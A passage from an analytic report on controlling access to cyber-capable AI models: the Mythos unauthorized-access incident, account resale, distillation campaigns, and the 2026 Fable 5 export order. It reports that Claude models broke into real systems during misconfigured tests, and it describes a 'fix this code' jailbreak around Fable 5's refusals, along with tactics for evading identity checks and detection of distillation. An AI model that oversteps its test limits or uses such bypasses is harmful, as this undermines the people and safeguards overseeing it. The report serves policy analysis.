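That is still too much for many banks, hospitals and law firms, whose rules limit who may see their information. Penetration testers' clients may object as well. Some organizations have an exemption that lets them use the program without data retention, but it covers only internal use, so firms can't rely on it when testing clients' systems.

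Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that the company designed with more than 100 customers, including large US banks:

1. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a moving window of recent activity for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins.
3. The systems send any warning directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

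Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage. It planned to make the service broadly available in the fall of 2026 but had not done so by early December.

The arrangement should work well when criminals steal a bank employee's login, since the bank wants to stop them and its staff know what normal activity looks like. It would work badly if the customer were the attacker, because a fake company set up to pass the verification check would receive the warnings about its own attacks. A dishonest insider might see them too, as Peter Williams could have at Trenchant, where he oversaw the investigation into the theft of exploits he had stolen himself. Anthropic limits the service to eligible organizations, so the arrangement depends heavily on how carefully it chooses them.

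Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers also need staff to review the alerts. A large bank already employs people to do that around the clock, but the four-person testing firm probably doesn't. If the firm can't get the service, it will have to persuade its clients to let Anthropic store details of their security weaknesses for 30 days.

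## Unapproved access to Mythos and the resale of accounts

On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since April 7, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. They reportedly got access through a contractor, so Anthropic's care in choosing its partners did not keep them out.

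### How the group reached the model

Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, who backed up the story with screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. The forum was a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models, according to Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026).

One member worked for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group combined this person's login credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI. The breach details helped the group guess the model's web address because Anthropic used the same naming pattern for its other models.

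Knowing a private service's address shouldn't be enough to open it, since the server can also check whether the login has permission to use it. Either the contractor's login already had permission to use Mythos, or the contractor's environment lacked that check. The published reports don't establish which.

The reports also differ on what the contractor's employee did. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says a worker got into the model and then gave colleagues access. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) says only that the employee appears to have helped. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* adds that the users exploited accounts and API keys that penetration testing vendors shared among their staff, but the other reports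 don't mention this.

Tom's Hardware traces the Mercor breach to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that hackers had compromised. The security of Mythos therefore depended partly on software that one of Anthropic's suppliers had chosen.

### What the users did and what Anthropic found

The group used Mythos for "building simple websites", according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. Its members reportedly avoided hacking tasks, partly because they only wanted to play with a new model and partly because such requests might have alerted Anthropic. This account comes from Bloomberg, whose source had a reason to make the group look harmless. The source also said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

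Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the activity went further. The statement does not confirm the source's story. Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial* adds that the environment was separate from the systems that serve paying customers.

By early December, Anthropic had apparently not published the results of its investigation. Outsiders still don't know how many people used the model, when Anthropic shut them out, or whether anyone else got access the same way. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*).

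A reporter, not Anthropic, revealed the access. Hart (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* that the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik argued Anthropic should have been able to spot it, because the company can log and track how people use its models. Classifiers that look for dangerous requests would not have flagged a request for a website. Checking each login against a list of approved users would have worked whatever the group typed, though that list may have been long. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which he thought made a leak almost inevitable.

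Lindner also concluded that if hobbyists had gained access to Mythos, China must already have done so. The suspicion is reasonable, since a state could put in far more effort than a Discord group, but neither he nor anyone else has published evidence of it.

A few months later, in July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that it ran without cyber safeguards. An outside evaluation partner had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that watching the test logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security. No unapproved person was involved this time, but Anthropic had again relied on a supplier's settings without noticing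 that they were wrong.

### The market for resold access

The Discord group apparently wanted Mythos out of curiosity. A much larger market sells access to ordinary AI models, mostly to people in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

Qian (2026) describes this market in detail. It centers on "transfer stations", which pass a customer's requests to Anthropic through someone else's account and send back the answers. Anthropic sees the transfer station's connection rather than the customer's.

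Other businesses supply the accounts, which they register in bulk or buy. Smaller resellers buy access wholesale and repackage it for individuals. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so when Anthropic closes one operator's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain and a replacement can start within hours.

The customers include professors, students, programmers, companies and hobbyists. Some want to get around the regional ban and others want a lower price, according to Willison's (2026) *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, which summarizes an investigation by Matt Lenhard. A few collect the answers to train other models.

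Resold access typically costs 70% to 90% less than Anthropic charges. Sellers can charge so little partly because they split subscriptions among many users or pay with stolen cards. Some also cheat their customers by substituting a weaker model. Qian cites an audit of 17 such services by CISPA, a German research center. In that audit, access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the real model. Some Chinese developers believe the real profit comes from selling logs of customers' conversations, but Qian found no confirmation of who buys them.

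In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government ID and a live selfie. According to Qian, account sellers responded with forged documents, AI-generated faces, and real people in poorer countries whom agents recruited to pass the checks. Criminals may later use the recruits' faces for bank fraud.

Qian's evidence on this comes from informal conversations and desk research, and no one has counted how many accounts passed the checks dishonestly. Anthropic applied the checks only to selected users, so cheap access in the spring of 2026 doesn't prove that the checks fail. The checks probably raised suppliers' costs. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, expects sellers to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban because they can make so much money.

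### The campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba

Someone who buys enough access to a model can copy some of its skills through *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on the stronger model's answers. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic forbids outsiders to distill Claude.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller's network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect.

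In a June 10 letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a later, larger campaign that collected more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, based on a copy of the letter that Reuters saw. Uren reports more than 25,000.

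Spread over 45 days, that is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A programmer could easily exceed 26 in an afternoon, so the average account's volume would not have stood out. Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of nearly identical prompts, synchronized timing or shared payment methods.

Alibaba had no comment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese AI company's research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's technology. He correctly noted that distillation is common across the industry, but that doesn't answer the charge about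 fake accounts. In February, Anthropic explained how it traced accounts to the three companies, for instance by matching account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The news reports on the June letter don't describe comparable evidence against Alibaba.

The campaign targeted software engineering and the ability to carry out long tasks with tools, both of which are also useful for hacking. Anthropic told the senators that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner, though the reports don't include an estimate of how much sooner. Withholding Mythos can't prevent this kind of copying, because the copier can learn from generally available models.

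US export controls didn't cover large-scale distillation either, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June. Two senators planned an amendment that would blacklist or sanction Chinese companies caught doing it.

### Whether anyone sold verified accounts or restricted models

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People without approval used Mythos in April | A live demonstration and screenshots; Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating | Fairly strong |
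| The same group could use other unreleased Anthropic models | Bloomberg's unnamed source | Weak |
| Resellers sell access to ordinary Claude models | Anthropic's own findings, Qian's research and Lenhard's investigation | Strong |
| Fraudsters got accounts through security research programs | A statement by Anthropic, without figures | Moderate |
| Someone sold access to Mythos | No report that the Discord group paid or charged anyone | No direct evidence |
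| Someone sold an account with verified cyber access | No case in Qian's account or Willison's summary | No direct evidence |

The closest thing to evidence that people have abused verified access is a statement Anthropic made in February. The company said that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited security research programs, educational accounts and startups, and that it had tightened verification for all three. It didn't say whether any of the fraudulent accounts had looser cyber safeguards, and the statement predates the three tiers that Anthropic introduced in October.

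The lack of a documented sale is only mildly reassuring, because anyone selling a verified account would want to do it quietly. A public offer could help the provider find and close the account. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already linked AI-assisted attacks to illegally resold access to commercial models, so there is probably demand. But an advertisement for Mythos wouldn't prove that the seller had it, since resellers often substitute weaker models.

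### Six ways trusted access can fail

If the contractor's employee shared a login deliberately, the Mythos incident involved both a dishonest insider and a careless supplier, and these two problems require different controls.

| Failure | Control meant to stop it | Evidence on the control |
|---|---|---|
| False applicant | Checks on identity, employer and past work | Cobalt Strike's maker caught an impostor posing as a detective, but fake companies reportedly bought Brute Ratel |
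| Dishonest insider | Background checks, named users, independent review of logs | Outsiders raised the alarm about both Peter Williams and the HackerOne employee |
| Stolen account | Hardware keys, short-lived credentials, alerts about unusual use | Makes phishing much harder; no published theft rates for verified cyber accounts |
| Careless supplier | Separate permission for each model, monitoring of suppliers' systems | Failed to stop the Discord group, which used Mythos for two weeks before a reporter revealed it |
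| Resale | Identity checks, limits on users, approved networks | Ordinary accounts remained on sale after identity checks began; no published results for cyber programs |
| Copying from outputs | Detecting patterns across accounts, blocking suspicious requests | Anthropic caught MiniMax during its campaign, but Alibaba's alleged campaign was larger |

Resale and theft can look alike to a provider because in both cases a stranger is using an approved person's account. Alerts sent to the customer, as under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, help against theft because the account holder will help stop it, but they would only warn a reseller. The provider therefore has to investigate suspected resale itself, which is harder if it has agreed not to read the customer's records.

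Verification should prevent resale better in cyber programs than it does for ordinary accounts. A transfer station can replace a closed ordinary account within hours. A reseller that lost an account with Anthropic's Red Team Access would need another organization that could pass a review lasting two weeks or more.

Limiting the number of users also helps protect a model from being copied. Anthropic allows up to 75 people per organization in Red Team Access. If each made 26 requests a day, the average in the alleged Alibaba campaign, they would need about 40 years to collect 28.8 million exchanges. To finish in 45 days, each would have to make more than 8,500 requests a day. AI agents can send requests at that rate, but the traffic would be conspicuous unless the organization already used agents heavily. The limit is much less useful against someone who wants a few hundred working exploits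 rather than a copy of the model.

Suppliers are harder to control because a provider may have to give them access before it has finished testing a model's safeguards. To find out what the model can do, evaluators often need a version without those safeguards. Each added recipient is another possible source of a leak, as with Microsoft's vulnerability notices.

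## The US order of June 2026 to bar foreign nationals

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government withdrew the order 18 days later but has kept a role in deciding who gets access to the most capable models.

### From launch to shutdown

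Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, to assess Amazon's findings. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes the method behind them. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable 5 for a security review. It refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the patches, which took several manual steps.

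Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The two accounts are compatible, because a script that tests a patch often has to attempt the attack, and the same script could work against an unpatched computer.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required a license before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

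Anthropic would therefore have needed proof of citizenship or permanent residence from every user, since blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Most American driver's licenses don't show either status. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that many requests come from other companies' software and from AI agents. In those cases, Anthropic may know which company is paying but not which employee is making the request. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic disabled both models within hours.

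| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | General public | A few Glasswing partners |
| June 12–26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26–30 | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| From July 1 | General public worldwide | Vetted US organizations, with wider access under discussion |

### Export controls and deemed exports

Export controls require companies to get a license before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If the hospital's researcher were a Canadian working in Ohio on a temporary visa, showing her controlled technical plans would count as exporting them to Canada. A US citizen or permanent resident could see the same plans without a license.

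The Department imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a license. The Department had often used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

The main legal dispute is whether using a model counts as a release of technology. The Canadian researcher types a question and gets an answer, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's computers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law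 didn't cover it.

The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. Anthropic had given this argument some support two days before the order, when it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of doing that. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak because people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed export rule excludes that version. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers another theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build attack tools. That theory fits the law better, but it better justifies controlling dangerous answers than banning all use.

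The order's scope was also hard to reconcile with its stated legal basis. The Department cited a regulation on military intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia, but applied the license requirement to foreigners from every country. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government withdrew the order a week later, so a court may have little reason to rule on it.

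### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that the models might reach military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He didn't explain in the letter what those agencies would do with them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass gave users something close to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

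Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed nothing unusual. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The company argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would stop.

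The public evidence favors Anthropic on the technical question. Moussouris reached a similar conclusion, though Anthropic had chosen her to review the findings. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the bureau that administers export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). The government hasn't published that evaluation. Kessler said such assessments are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

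Officials may still have had reason to act before they were certain. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if a bypass might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious response is to stop access before settling the technical dispute. That argument supports a short pause on Fable 5 better than a ban on both models. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, so a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was little evidence of the risk from Mythos 5's approved users.

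Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also worried Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern would have been a reason to review particular partners.

Some critics suspected a political motive for the order. Earlier in the year, President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). A federal judge struck down the Pentagon's label in August (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Her ruling dealt with the Pentagon's action, so it doesn't establish why the Commerce Department acted.

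### What the shutdown cost defenders

Approved American defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and ordinary users lost access to Fable 5 for almost three. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organized a letter to the government that more than 100 security professionals signed. The signers warned that Chinese open models were only months behind and that taking the best tools from defenders without good reason was dangerous, according to The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's frontier cybersecurity AI models*.

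Nobody appears to have measured how many fixes the shutdown delayed. The models had been out for only three days, so few teams could have built much of their work around them. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Glasswing partners could presumably return to the older Mythos Preview. The shutdown may have done more damage to planning, since a hospital can't rely on a tool that might suddenly become unavailable.

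The order also had a more lasting downside for defenders. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When it blocks a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. Moussouris had predicted this problem because asking a model to fix code and test the result is ordinary defensive work.

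### Reporting a bypass after June 2026

The Amazon researchers found a weakness in the model's safeguards, and within days the government had cut off hundreds of millions of people's access to it. Safe harbors for AI research protect the person who reports a flaw, but they don't limit what a government does with the report. A researcher who depends on the model for her work may now hesitate to report a minor bypass, and a competitor of the developer has a reason to exaggerate its severity.

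It is unclear exactly how Amazon's findings reached the government. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, and Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, so officials may see serious findings that researchers submit through its HackerOne program.

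Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which could make an overreaction less likely. Anthropic's proposal scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it.

"Fix this code" would score high on the last point, since anyone can type it, but very low on the first if Anthropic's tests are right. A researcher can help by trying the same prompts on older models and including the results in her report. But the scale is voluntary, so officials don't have to follow it.

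### Government's role in choosing users

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, the president had promised a lighter approach in an executive order. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA designates these models based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The executive order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

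It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including these models where appropriate. Under another provision, the attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That provision has no exception for good-faith research, so researchers still depend on the Justice Department's charging policy.

On June 5, the president signed a national security memorandum to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. It also directs agencies to protect frontier models from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Ondrejka adds that it calls for a national test range for security AI, but only if money is available.

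In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to voluntarily limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and gave officials the partners' names, but objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* to making such a process the long-term default. It released the model broadly on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

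These arrangements are only partly voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's process. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic, he wrote that the Department could reimpose them if the company broke its commitments, which include reporting malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Since October, Anthropic has also worked with the government to review each application for its highest access tier.

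Researchers and companies have little recourse if officials object to them. The executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and the government has published no criteria for who counts as a trusted partner. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans asked what evidence the Department had used, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and who could restore access. Kessler later confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said no such review was required.

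### Allied governments and companies

When Mythos 5 partially returned on June 26, access depended on a list of approved employers instead of on nationality. The new letter allowed approved institutions to give the model to their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees to use it again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A French engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use Mythos 5, but would have lost access if she had moved to a bank in Paris.

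Anthropic had announced that month that it was extending Glasswing to more than 15 countries. When the controls ended on June 30, it restored access to Fable 5 worldwide but was still negotiating with the US government over foreign partners' access to Mythos 5. European officials complained to Semafor about depending on decisions made in Washington, and some European lawmakers called America's power to cut off access a "kill switch". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode at the G7 summit as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. If allies respond by adopting open models, the United States will have less influence over how people use AI for hacking.

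### Nationality as a test of trust

Nationality has some relevance to risk. A foreign government may be able to compel its citizens to share information, and American courts can more easily reach someone who lives in the United States. But the June order treated a British hospital and a Russian intelligence officer alike. Microsoft's rules for early vulnerability notices address the risk of compelled sharing more precisely because they depend on members' legal duties.

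Insider cases in the security industry give mixed support for screening by nationality. Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin, who carried out ransomware attacks while working in incident response, are Americans and would have passed. Peter Williams, an Australian who sold exploits to a Russian broker, would have failed unless he had become a permanent resident, but the same rule would have excluded every Australian defender without that status.

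In the earlier screening example, the check refused about six honest applicants for each malicious one it stopped. A ban on all foreigners would match that ratio only if about one in seven foreign applicants were malicious, while the example assumed one in 100 among all applicants. A foreign spy might do far more harm than an ordinary criminal, which would justify more wrongful refusals. But spies are also the applicants best able to get around the ban, by buying a stolen American account or setting up an American company.

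A nationality rule can also exclude people the developer needs. Rozenshtein notes that barring Anthropic's foreign employees could have kept some researchers from fixing the problem that worried the government.

Export control law already offers an alternative to restrictions based on nationality. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" to its controls in terms so broad that they covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Moussouris served on the US expert group that helped renegotiate the terms, and after years of negotiation this defensive work was exempted. The exemptions depend on what people are doing, so they can protect a foreign incident responder as well as an American one.
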